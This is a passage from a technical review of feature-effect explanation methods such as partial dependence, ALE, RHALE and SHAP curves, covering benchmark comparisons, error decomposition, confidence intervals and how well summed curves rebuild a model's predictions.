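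The number of corners doubles with each added feature. Each row needs 256 queries for 8 features, 2,048 for the 11 features of the bike-hire model and more than a million for 20. The same queries are used for every feature's curve, so the method is nearly as fast as ALE when there are few features. With 500 rows, drawing all the curves took 0.13 seconds for 4 features, compared with 0.11 for ALE, but 0.65 seconds for 8 features, compared with 0.22. The corners also get farther from the row as features are added. If δ equals the interval width and there are more than four features, the corners are farther from the row than ALE ever moves it.

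### PD, ALE, DALE and A2D2E on additive functions

Chang and Chang's main test used six additive functions with two to eight features, so each feature's own term is a fair reference for all four methods. The model was a nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training rows. They trained it on 100 noisy rows per feature and repeated the test 100 times. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true curves, averaged over the features. They call their two correlated settings "low" and "high" dependence, but the correlation between x₁ and the other features works out to 0.94 in the "low" setting and 0.99 in the "high" one.

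The table gives the results for three of the functions. Function A is x₁ + x₂² with an unused x₃, function B has four features with fairly large effects, and function C has four features but depends mostly on x₁. The last column gives the error from drawing a flat line for every feature, calculated from the formulas.

| Function | Correlation with x₁ | PD | ALE | DALE | A2D2E | Flat lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
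| A | 0 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.57 | 0.84 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.94 | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.99 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.57 | 1.52 | 1.57 |

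DALE's errors match those of flat lines for all six functions, because a nearest-neighbour model's predictions change mostly in jumps and the slope between jumps is zero. These scores show that DALE doesn't suit this kind of model, but they don't measure its accuracy on smooth models. On a smooth function like the one in DALE's own test, A2D2E and DALE had almost identical errors, such as 3.14 and 3.15 with one interval.

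With independent features, PD was the most accurate method for all six functions. ALE estimates the same effect in this case but was probably noisier because it used fewer rows for each slope. For function A, ALE split the 300 rows into 40 intervals of seven or eight rows each, while PD used all 300 rows for every point on the curve.

A2D2E was more accurate than ALE in all 18 combinations of function and correlation, and more accurate than PD in nine of the 12 with correlated features. Ordinary ALE was more accurate than PD in only seven of those 12, so even a correlation of 0.94 doesn't guarantee that an ALE curve will be more accurate than a PD curve. The test has no results for moderate correlations.

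For function C at a correlation of 0.99, PD and ALE did worse than flat lines, and the model is a likely cause. A nearest-neighbour model that gives all four features equal weight when measuring distance spreads the effect of x₁, the most important feature, across all of them, so even an accurate explanation of the model would score badly. The same problem affects x₃ in function A, where the feature is unused but its PD curve sloped upward. The model responds to x₃ even near the data, because rows with a higher x₃ also tend to have higher x₁ and x₂. Chang and Chang attribute the slope to extrapolation instead, and this test can't separate the two explanations. The simulations by Heiß and colleagues address this kind of problem.

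In another test, Chang and Chang used a Gaussian process, a model whose length scale controls how quickly its predictions can change. The function had a sharp peak in x₁, and the correlation was again 0.99. At length scales between 0.03 and 0.05, ALE's error rose sharply while A2D2E's stayed low. Between 0.1 and 0.3, where the model predicted best, PD and A2D2E had similar errors. A2D2E's advantage was therefore greatest when the model was poorly tuned.

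Of their functions with interactions, x₁x₂ − x₂x₃ + x₄x₁ gives the most informative results:

| Dependence | PD | ALE | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| "Low" | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| "High" | 0.802 | 0.175 | 0.172 |

The reference is the effect for independent features. For this function, that is also what PD estimates at any correlation, because each PD curve depends only on the averages of the other features. PD still had by far the largest error with correlated features, which is better evidence against it than a test that defines ALE as correct. However, flat lines would have scored about 0.15, so none of the three methods was useful at the highest correlation.

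### A benchmark for single predictions

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods for explaining the predictions of neural networks that sort rows into three classes. Each of the three tasks had 5,000 rows and 20 features, of which only five or six mattered. A formula gave each class a score, and the correct label was the class with the highest score after noise was added. The scores were linear in one task, included sines and squares in another, and included products such as x₀x₁ in the third.

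The comparison also included SHAP, LIME, input × gradient and integrated gradients. Input × gradient multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope, and integrated gradients averages slopes along a path from a baseline to the row. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, is a version of input × gradient that emphasises the directions in which the model's scores usually vary. The table gives the rank correlation between the features' explained and true importance, and then the share of credit that went to useless features.

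| Method | Linear | Sines and squares | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
| Input × gradient | 0.52, 30% | 0.40, 46% | 0.43, 54% |

Katakam concludes that no method is best in every setting, although AGOP-IxG led on both of these measures in all three tasks. The conclusion is based partly on a third measure, the share of the truly most important features that a method also ranks at the top. LIME led on that measure in the linear task, with 0.915 to AGOP-IxG's 0.895, and SHAP led by only 0.001 in the task with sines and squares.

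Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets, one on income and one on credit-card default. The test replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the network and recorded the loss of accuracy. AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods on the income data and third on the credit data, but the differences were tiny. This test measures how well a method ranks features over a whole dataset, so the method that does best on it may not do best on a test of single predictions.

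The reference for the two nonlinear tasks is the input × gradient of the true scores, which resembles Katakam's own method. That resemblance alone can't explain the ranking, since plain input × gradient did much worse. A bigger problem is that labels don't determine the scores. Adding the same function of x₁ to all three scores leaves every label unchanged but changes the true importance of x₁. A network can therefore predict every label correctly using scores that differ from the formula's, and a perfect explanation of that network would be marked down for not matching the reference.

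### Where the reference decides the ranking

The studies agree that PD is hard to beat when features are independent and the test measures only each feature's average effect, but that strong dependence can make PD curves from a trained model badly wrong. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) gives another example, in which two highly correlated features have equally strong but opposite effects on survival. The PD curves were almost flat, while the ALE curves showed both effects. The best method therefore depends on how strongly the features are related, as Selbæk and Hammer also found.

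Testing each method against the quantity it is meant to estimate can reveal software mistakes that a comparison between methods may hide. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) found that a common algorithm for SHAP values in tree models gave biased estimates of the model's marginal SHAP values, while a new algorithm, FastPD, did not. The choice of data can still favour a method in such tests. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used normally distributed features so that the true values could be calculated, and notes that this helped the methods that assume normal data.

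When methods estimate different quantities, their ranking can change completely depending on which reference they are compared with. The table below uses the exact curves for x₁ in the earlier example, x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. Each number is the root-mean-square difference between a curve and a reference.

| Exact curve | PD as reference | ALE as reference | Conditional mean as reference |
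|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0.64 | 1.85 |
| ALE | 0.64 | 0 | 1.21 |
| Conditional mean | 1.85 | 1.21 | 0 |

PD drops from first to last when the reference changes from PD to the conditional mean. These gaps are large relative to the PD curve's standard deviation of 1. The choice of reference doesn't favor any method in the comparisons between ALE, DALE and A2D2E, because the three share a target. It also doesn't explain PD's poor result on the function with products, where the reference was PD's own target.

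## How much of a curve is error

After choosing a target quantity, an analyst still needs to know how far the estimated curve lies from it. Heiß and colleagues split this error into four parts for PD and ALE. Most of these shrink as the analyst adds rows, but the model's own bias can stay large even when the curve looks precise.

### The four parts

Let f now stand for the true function and f̂ for the trained model. T is the height of the true PD curve at some value x, and C is the height of the curve the analyst draws from f̂ and a sample of rows. C depends on chance through both the training set used to fit f̂ and the sample of rows used to compute the average.

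To separate the two, let A be the average of C over all the samples of rows that the analyst might have drawn, with the model held fixed. Let Ā be the average of A over all the models that the learning algorithm might have produced. Then

C − T = (C − A) + (A − Ā) + (Ā − T)

Now square both sides and average over everything random. C − A averages zero for any fixed model, and A − Ā averages zero over the models, so the cross-products vanish:

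E[(C − T)²] = (Ā − T)² + E[(A − Ā)²] + E[(C − A)²]

The last term is the estimation variance, which comes from averaging over a limited number of rows. The middle term is the model variance, which comes from training on one particular dataset. The first term is the squared bias, and it has two sources. If P is the exact PD of the trained model, then

Ā − T = E[A − P] + (E[P] − T)

The estimation bias, E[A − P], is a systematic error in estimating the model's own curve. The model bias, E[P] − T, is a systematic error in what the algorithm learns. The two biases are added before squaring, so they can partly cancel. The same algebra works for ALE.

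PD has no estimation bias when it is computed on rows that were not used to train the model. Its model bias is the model's systematic error at (x, Z), averaged over all values of Z in the population, and so includes errors from extrapolation.

ALE's model bias comes from systematic errors in the difference between the model's predictions at the two edges of each bin, for the rows in that bin. If the bins are narrow, the model's errors far from the data don't contribute to this bias. But ALE has two estimation biases that PD lacks. Bins of finite width only approximate the integral in ALE's definition, and a bin with no rows has no difference to add to the sum.

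### Why ALE needs more rows

The PD estimate at x is an average of n ICE heights, so its estimation variance is the variance of those heights divided by n. For the model x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2, with both features standard normal, a row's centred ICE height is 2 + 2x₂, which has a variance of 4. The standard error of the PD curve there is therefore √(4/250) = 0.13 with 250 rows and 0.06 with 1,250.

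ALE estimates each step of the curve from only the rows in one bin. If every bin has rows, its estimation variance at x is the sum, over all the bins up to x, of

(variance of the differences in bin k) / (number of rows in bin k)

With K equally filled bins, each bin has n/K rows, so every term contains the factor K/n where PD has 1/n.

This matters more the more jagged the model is. In a smooth model, narrower bins contain fewer rows but also have smaller differences, and the two effects roughly cancel. A tree model's predictions change in jumps, which don't get smaller when the bins do. Suppose there are 1,000 rows, and at one feature value the prediction jumps up by 1 for half of them and down by 1 for the other half. PD estimates the average jump from all 1,000 rows, with a standard error of 0.03. ALE with 10 bins uses only the 100 rows in the bin that contains the jump, so its standard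 error is 0.10. With 100 bins it uses only 10 rows, and the standard error is 0.32.

PD and ALE both have no estimation variance when the model has no interactions involving the feature, provided the PD curve is centred. The ICE curves then differ only in height, so the centred PD curve is the same whichever rows the analyst averages. The height of an uncentred curve still depends on which rows are in the sample. In ALE, every row in a bin gives the same difference, so one row per bin is enough.

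Heiß and colleagues checked this by applying both methods directly to known functions. PD's error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size for a feature with interactions, and was negligible at every sample size for a feature without them. For the feature without interactions, ALE's error dropped sharply once there were as many rows as bins.

### Training rows or holdout rows

Some practitioners prefer to compute a curve from the training rows because there are more of them. Others prefer rows held out from training because an overfitted model has learned some of the noise in its training data.

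The main simulation by Heiß and colleagues compares the options. Besides the correlated function x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ and the wave formula, it uses a standard test function called Friedman1:

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

Its seven features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two of them have no effect. The learners were a spline model, with smooth terms for single features and pairs, and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Heiß and colleagues tuned one version of each for accuracy and set up another to overfit. With 1,250 or 10,000 rows and 30 repetitions, they drew the curves in three ways:

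- They trained the model on all the rows and drew the curve from the same rows.
- They trained it on 80% of the rows and drew the curve from the other 20%.
- They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models on 80% of the rows each, draws each model's curve from the 20% it has not seen, and averages the five curves.

The table gives the variance of the curve for x₁ in Friedman1 with XGBoost and 1,250 rows. The number in brackets is the part due to estimation, and the rest is model variance.

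| Model and curve | Training rows | Holdout rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, PD | 0.022 (0.001) | 0.028 (0.004) | 0.019 (0.001) |
| Tuned, ALE | 0.034 (0.011) | 0.094 (0.074) | 0.030 (0.015) |
| Overfitted, PD | 0.086 (0.003) | 0.112 (0.015) | 0.046 (0.003) |
| Overfitted, ALE | 1.02 (0.60) | 4.66 (3.14) | 0.66 (0.57) |

The highest variance, 4.66, corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.2 on a curve whose true height varies by only about 7. PD's estimation variance is about five times higher with holdout rows than with training rows, which matches the 1/n rule because there are a fifth as many holdout rows. Cross-validation reduces the model variance because it averages five models. For the overfitted ALE curve, the model variance fell from 0.43 with training rows to 0.08 with cross-validation.

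The true function has no interactions involving x₄, so in theory an ALE curve for x₄ could have no estimation variance. With the overfitted trees and holdout rows, the variance was 3.84. Heiß and colleagues point out that XGBoost can learn interactions that the true function doesn't have, and the variance depends on the interactions in the model.

Reusing the training rows to compute PD and ALE caused no noticeable extra bias, even in overfitted models. One plausible reason is that neither method compares predictions with outcomes, so memorising the training outcomes gives a model no advantage. The choice of rows does matter for permutation importance, which makes that comparison to measure how much a model's error grows when one feature is shuffled.

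Cross-validation usually had the lowest variance, but not always the lowest total error. For the tuned spline model on the correlated function with 1,250 rows, the mean squared error of the ALE curve for x₁ was 0.002 with training rows, 0.015 with holdout rows and 0.010 with cross-validation. Empty bins probably explain most of the difference. Spreading 250 holdout rows over about 100 bins leaves around eight bins empty on average. Each of the five cross-validation curves also uses only 250 rows, and averaging the curves doesn't remove a bias they share.

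Heiß and colleagues conclude that using the training rows is safe in practice and often preferable, and that cross-validation is safer when a model may be overfitted. That is reasonable advice for someone with a fixed table of data, though ALE with few rows also needs fewer bins. However, the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of reusing training rows, because the holdout curves also used fewer rows and a model trained on less data. No theory yet covers the training-row or cross-validation results, and all the data for a given function came from one distribution, so the findings may not hold if the population changes after training. The variance split is also rough. For one overfitted ALE curve, the estimation variance was estimated at 2.36, larger than the total of 1.91, which is impossible for the exact quantities.

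### Choosing ALE's bins

Heiß and colleagues computed the reference effects with the same bins as the estimates, so their results leave out the error from bins that are too wide. The Effector tutorial shows this error with the sine function whose exact ALE curve for x₁ has a hump where x₁ is negative and is flat where x₁ is positive. The function's slope in x₁ varies from row to row with a standard deviation of 2.

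With five bins, the plot doesn't show the change at zero, where the hump ends and the flat part begins. The spread of the slopes in the central bin also comes out at about 4, twice the true value. This happens because the central bin runs from −0.1 to 0.1, and ALE moves each of its rows to both edges while keeping x₃ fixed, although x₃ would really have changed sign along with x₁. The estimated change averages −1.76 for rows with a negative x₃ and +0.59 for rows with a positive x₃. Since most rows in the bin have a negative x₃, the estimated curve falls by about 1.5 across the bin, while the exact curve falls by 0.59.

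With 50 bins, the curve is noisy and no longer flat above zero. The 20 rows above zero are spread over 25 bins, so many bins are empty and most of the others have a single row. The analyst can't tell from the two plots which one to trust.

RHALE, the extension of ALE by Gkolemis and colleagues that chooses the bins automatically, relies on a relation between the spread of slopes that an analyst measures in a bin and the real spread at each feature value:

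measured variance = average real variance + bin error

The bin error is how much the average slope varies within the bin. Suppose the slope is 2 for every row in the left half of a bin and −2 for every row in the right half. Rows with the same feature value have the same slope, so the real variance is zero, but the measured variance is 4. A straight line across this bin would be flat and miss the peak in the middle.

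The real variance, added up over the whole range and weighted by width, is the same however the analyst places the bins. The bins with the smallest total measured variance therefore also have the smallest total bin error, and the analyst can find them without knowing the exact curve. RHALE minimises

Σₖ (1 − α nₖ/n) × sₖ² × wₖ

where nₖ is the number of rows in bin k, sₖ² is the measured variance of their slopes and wₖ is the bin's width. The factor in brackets is a discount for bins with many rows, so RHALE merges bins when this costs little accuracy. Typical settings are α = 0.2 and at least 5% of the rows in each bin. The search uses dynamic programming, which finds the best set of edges on a fine grid without trying every combination. It takes a couple of seconds for up to about 100 grid steps, because the program computes each row's slope only once.

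In the tutorial, RHALE uses narrow bins for the hump and a single bin for the flat part, and it recovers a spread close to 2. Gkolemis and colleagues also tested it on a function with five straight segments, using 500 rows and 30 repetitions. RHALE estimated the average slopes and their spread better than any fixed number of bins did. On the Californian house-price network, it did nearly as well as the best fixed number of bins, which an analyst would not know in advance.

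The slope measure in these tests compares the average slope in each bin with the reference average over the same bin, so a single bin covering the whole range would score well even though it hid the shape of the curve. Bins that are too wide do score worse on the measure of spread, which makes RHALE's good results on both measures more convincing. But RHALE needs usable slopes, so it doesn't directly help with tree models, which had the most variable ALE curves in the simulations. For tree models, an analyst can use fewer bins, check how many rows each one contains and see whether the curve changes when the bin edges move.

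### What an analyst can estimate without the true function

Heiß and colleagues could measure every part of the error because they knew the true function. On real data, an analyst can estimate some of the parts:

| Part of the error | What is possible without the true function |
|---|---|
| Estimation variance | Calculate it from the spread of the ICE curves, or of the differences within ALE's bins |
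| Model variance | Train the model again on resampled data and compare the curves |
| Estimation bias | For PD, use holdout rows to remove it; for ALE, vary the bins and look for empty ones |
| Model bias | No general estimate exists |

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) turns the first two rows into confidence intervals for PD. The simpler kind keeps the model fixed. At each feature value, the analyst divides the standard deviation of the ICE heights by √n to get a standard error. This is enough for auditing a particular model, but it leaves out the model variance.

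The second kind includes it:

1. Draw a random part of the data and train the model on it.
2. Compute the PD curve from the remaining rows.
3. Repeat this m times, and average the m curves.
4. At each feature value, calculate the variance s² of the m heights around their average.
5. Draw the interval as the average ± t × √((1/m + c) × s²), where t comes from the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

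The constant c corrects for the m models sharing much of their training data. Without it, the interval's width would shrink towards zero as m grew, even though retraining on the same table adds no new data. Molnar and colleagues use c = n₂/n₁, the number of rows used for the curve divided by the number used for training. With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the data with the rest used for the curve, c is 0.58. A 95% interval is then ±1.73s, compared with ±0.55s without the correction.

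Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on one linear and one non-linear function, using linear models, single trees and random forests with 100 or 1,000 rows of data. They repeated each experiment 10,000 times and counted how often a 95% interval for PD contained its target. Without the correction, the intervals contained it only 33% to 59% of the time. With the correction, coverage rose to 80% to 95% when the training rows were drawn without replacement, and to 86% to 98% with the bootstrap, which draws them with replacement. Coverage reached the full 95% when every refit used fresh data, but real projects rarely have that much data. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits, because beyond about 20 the intervals hardly get narrower, and coverage worsens as refits are added.

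Their example with 918 heart-disease patients, which uses the conditional-mean version, shows how refitting can change the interpretation of a curve. The curve from one random forest rose with age and had a bump around 50. The average over 15 refits still rose, but the bump was smoother and the intervals were wider than those for the single model. Someone who saw only the first curve might have looked for a medical explanation for a bump that was partly due to chance variation in training.

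Some models provide their own uncertainty estimates, which don't require refitting but can miss the error from averaging over few rows. In another simulation, 95% intervals based only on the uncertainty of a linear model's coefficients covered the true PD 34% to 35% of the time, while intervals from refitting covered it 95% of the time. The comparison used raw PD curves. Centring the curve of a linear model without interactions removes the error from averaging, so these intervals missed uncertainty in the curve's height and would do much better for its shape.

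Economists often want the slope of a curve, which doesn't depend on its height. In *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024) use the slope of the PD curve and bootstrap its standard errors and confidence intervals. They prove that for an ordinary linear regression this slope equals the regression coefficient. An analyst can therefore compare a neural network with a regression on the same scale, as they did for models of house prices.

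Refitting a large model takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) avoids refitting for one type of model, a sum of curves built from boosted trees. It derives a formula for the confidence interval at each point on a feature's curve, using the estimated noise and a vector that records how the training data influence the curve there. After some preparation, the time to calculate an interval doesn't depend on the number of rows. The formula is specific to this type of model, so it doesn't apply to a black box.

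Missing data add uncertainty that refitting alone doesn't include. Analysts often fill each gap with one plausible value and then treat that value as observed. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) deleted 10% to 40% of the values in simulated tables and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. Filling each gap once made the intervals too narrow. Filling the gaps many times, refitting on every completed table and pooling the results brought coverage closer to 95% in most cases. The PD curves had very little bias whichever way Golchian and Wright filled the gaps, so an analyst couldn't have seen the problem by looking at the curve.

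### Narrow intervals and model bias

In the main simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the coverage figures for refitting measure how often the intervals contained the average PD curve that the learning algorithm would produce over many training sets, not the PD curve of the true function. A linear model fitted to their non-linear function can only produce straight lines, although the true PD curve for x₂ is −√(1 − x₂) plus a constant. Its corrected bootstrap intervals still had 89% coverage with 1,000 rows, because they usually contained the average straight line.

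Molnar and colleagues write that conclusions about the world depend critically on the assumption that the learner is unbiased, and that this assumption is difficult to test. Many algorithms are biased by design. The Lasso, for example, introduces a small systematic error to make predictions more stable.

The simulations by Heiß and colleagues show how large the bias can be compared with the variance. The table gives their results for x₁ in the correlated function, using tuned XGBoost models and holdout rows. Each method is compared with its own exact curve.

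| Rows | Curve | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | PD | 0.54 | 0.0123 | 0.301 |
| 1,250 | ALE | 0.15 | 0.0263 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | PD | 0.42 | 0.0042 | 0.180 |
| 10,000 | ALE | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

With 10,000 rows, the PD curve had a standard deviation of about 0.065, so a 95% interval that captured all of the variance would extend about 0.13 to either side. The typical bias was 0.42, more than three times that distance. An analyst would have seen a narrow band around a curve that was wrong over much of its length. Going from 1,250 to 10,000 rows narrowed the band by about 40% but reduced the bias by only 22%, so the extra data made the band more misleading.

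The likely cause is extrapolation into regions without data, which ALE mostly avoids. The tuned spline model can represent the true function closely and continues it smoothly into those regions, and its PD bias was only 0.02 with 10,000 rows.

Tuning for accurate predictions didn't reliably reduce the error in the PD curves. With 10,000 rows, the tuned XGBoost models had a larger PD error than the overfitted ones for x₁ (0.18 against 0.10) but a smaller one for x₂ (0.12 against 0.27).

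An analyst can sometimes detect model bias by fitting a different type of model. If a spline model and a boosted-tree model give partial dependence curves that differ by far more than their confidence intervals can explain, at least one of the models is biased. Agreement between the curves is weaker evidence that the models are unbiased, because both can share the same bias.

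## Rebuilding the model's predictions from its curves

An analyst who doesn't know the true function can still check a set of curves against the model they are meant to describe. The analyst adds up the curves, one per feature, and measures how closely the sum matches the model's predictions for rows not used to draw the curves. The sum is called an additive surrogate, and how closely it matches the model is called its fidelity.

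The earlier model x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features, predicts 8 for the row (2, 2) and 1.4 on average. At this row, the centred PD curves equal 2.0 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, so they rebuild a prediction of 1.4 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.9. The ALE curves rebuild 1.4 + 3.35 + 2.85 = 7.6. The conditional-mean curves rebuild 13.3, because each includes much of the other feature's effect and the sum counts it twice.

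Over many rows, the usual score is

R² = 1 − (average squared gap between the sum and the model's prediction) / (variance of the model's predictions)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, predicting the model's average for every row scores 0, and a sum that does worse than the average gets a negative score. Researchers have long judged surrogate models by comparing their outputs with the black box's, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 34 publications that did so. Most surrogates are trained to imitate the model, but here the analyst only adds up curves that already exist.

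### Explainability and interaction strength

*How Much Can We See?* (Szepannek, 2019) scored one PD curve at a time. Its explainability measure, Υ, is the R² above with a single curve in place of the sum. In a random forest for Boston house prices, the best curve was the one for the share of lower-status residents, with Υ = 0.51. The joint PD surface for that feature and the number of rooms reached 0.76. In *How much do we see?* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2023), the best single curve for a forest that predicted loan defaults scored only 0.22, and adding the loan's duration raised this to 0.30. The joint PD needed nine features to pass 0.8, which is too many to plot.

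Υ measures how much of a model one plot captures, but an accurate curve can have a low value. If a model adds up ten independent features with equal linear effects, each PD curve is exactly right but has Υ = 0.1, because only the sum of all ten curves reproduces the model.

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) adds up the ALE curves of all the features and defines interaction strength as 1 − R² for that sum. The name is based on Apley's theorem that a differentiable model equals the sum of its ALE components for single features, pairs and larger groups. Anything the single-feature curves leave out must therefore come from components for several features.

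Random forests had an interaction strength of 0.06 on bike-hire data and 0.30 on data about the age of abalone. A support vector machine, a model that predicts from similarity to selected training rows, was as accurate as the forest on the abalone data but had an interaction strength of only 0.12, so Molnar and colleagues suggest preferring it. On wine-quality data, the most accurate of 27 models had an interaction strength of 0.64, so its ALE curves together left most of the variation in its predictions unexplained.

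The measure depends on the data as well as the model. For the model x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, the interaction strength is 0.40 when the features are independent and 0.007 when their correlation is 0.9. The product term is the same in both cases, but the ALE curves can represent nearly all of it when the features are highly correlated. A low interaction strength therefore means that interactions matter little on the observed rows, though the model may still contain them.

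### Why PD curves add up best when features are independent

With independent features, no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce a model better than its PD curves do. Selbæk and Hammer derive this from the functional ANOVA decomposition and note that the result was already known. It can also be proved directly. Let m be the average prediction, let cⱼ be the centred PD curve of feature j, and let r be what the sum leaves over:

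r = f − m − Σ cⱼ(xⱼ)

1. Because the features are independent, the average prediction among rows with a given xⱼ is the PD curve's value, m + cⱼ(xⱼ).
2. Among those rows, every other feature's curve averages zero, because the curves are centred and the other features don't depend on xⱼ.
3. The leftover r therefore averages zero at every value of every feature.
4. Any other additive function equals the PD sum plus some d, where d is also a sum of single-feature functions. Its mean squared error is E[(r − d)²] = E[r²] − 2E[rd] + E[d²].
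5. Each part of d depends on one feature only, and r averages zero at each of that feature's values, so E[rd] = 0. The error is E[r²] + E[d²], which can't be smaller than E[r²].

The shortfall from 1 then equals the share of the model's variance that comes from interactions. Multiplying each curve by a coefficient chosen by least squares doesn't improve the fit, because with independent features and enough data, every useful curve gets a coefficient of 1.

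Steps 1 and 2 both fail when features are dependent. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) extends the underlying decomposition to dependent features under mild conditions, but the single-feature parts of the extended decomposition generally differ from the PD curves. The example's scores below show how much dependence can matter. They come from the exact curves, so they contain no sampling error.

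| Curves added up | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.9, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.600 | 0.646 | 0.963 |
| ALE | 0.600 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Conditional mean | 0.600 | 0.312 | 0.982 |
| SHAP, marginal masking | 0.600 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| SHAP, conditional masking | 0.600 | 0.979 | 0.985 |
| Best additive function | 0.600 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

At a correlation of 0.9, PD scores 0.646 even though both of its curves are exactly right by PD's definition. The curves leave out the product term, which averages to zero over all combinations of x₁ and x₂ but not over the combinations that occur. Refitting raises the score by multiplying the curve for x₂ by 2.8, so that it approximates the product. The sum of the curves then predicts well, but the enlarged curve no longer shows the average effect of setting x₂. Refitting can therefore help detect dependence, but it doesn't correct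 a PD curve.

### Turning SHAP and LIME into curves

Selbæk and Hammer used this check to compare PD, ALE, SHAP and LIME. Their main score gives every curve a weight of 1 and fits only the overall level. They decided against feeding the curves into a flexible learner, because it could rediscover interactions by itself and the explanation would get credit for them.

PD and ALE provide curves. SHAP gives a number for each feature in each row, so Selbæk and Hammer sorted the rows into 20 bins by feature value, averaged the Shapley values in each bin and joined the averages with straight lines. LIME gives the slopes of a linear model fitted around each row, so they multiplied each slope by the distance between the row's feature value and the feature's mean, then binned the results in the same way.

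They also warn against adding up the Shapley values in each training row and predicting a new row by interpolating between the totals. A row's Shapley values always add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so the totals depend only on the model's predictions. Invented Shapley values with the same row totals would therefore score equally well.

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, had already turned summed PD curves and averaged SHAP curves into predictors. On bike-hire data, the unaveraged Shapley values predicted hires with an error of 0.37, about the same as the neural network they explained, but averaging them into curves raised the error to 1.02. Tan and colleagues also tested people with some knowledge of machine learning, and only a third of those who saw five additive curves could work out how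 the prediction for 11:00 would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20 degrees. A high score therefore shows that the curves contain information about the model, but readers may still fail to extract it.

### Scores on thirteen real datasets

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, with 270 to 8,192 rows each, and nine synthetic designs from the generator described earlier. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on each. They repeated everything over 20 random splits, drawing the curves from 75% of the rows and scoring them on the rest.

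The table gives the average R² against the model's predictions on the real data. For the last column, the heights within each curve were shuffled, so each curve had the same set of effects but at the wrong feature values.

| Method | Weights of 1 | Refitted weights | Weights of 1, heights shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
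| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The score's collapse under shuffling shows that it depends on the shape of the curves, but the size of the drop has little to do with quality. If a sum of curves is unrelated to the predictions, its R² is minus its own variance divided by the model's variance, so flat curves lower the score less than steep ones. LIME's score fell the least because its fitting procedure shrinks slopes towards zero.

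To compare the methods, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the results within each dataset and ran paired tests across the 13 averages. The dataset is the right unit because the splits and models within it share most of their data. SHAP scored 0.096 higher than PD and 0.085 higher than ALE (p = 0.019 for both, after correction for multiple tests). The 0.011 difference between PD and ALE could easily be chance (p = 0.78). LIME did worse than the other three methods.

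Refitting reduces SHAP's lead over PD from 0.096 to 0.018. A coefficient can only stretch or shrink a curve, so the PD curves had mostly the right shapes but the wrong scale for predicting. The same is true of LIME, whose score rose by 0.22. For showing where a curve rises and falls, the methods are much closer than the headline ranking suggests.

The ranking also depends on what the curves are used to predict. Selbæk and Hammer scored them against the real outcomes by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black-box models averaged 0.917, and an additive spline model trained directly on the outcomes reached 0.900. SHAP scored 0.895, PD 0.890, ALE 0.870 and LIME 0.845. A plain linear model, which used no explanation, scored 0.883, higher than ALE and LIME.

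Fidelity to a model and accuracy about the outcome can differ even more. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a linear surrogate to imitate a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the real costs, while a linear regression trained on the costs reached 0.78. The gap between the two linear models is surprisingly large. If the surrogate was the best linear fit to the network on the same rows, about 85% of the network's squared error would have to be linear in the features. The gap may therefore partly reflect how the data were split or the surrogate was fitted.

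### The refitting gain as a sign of dependence

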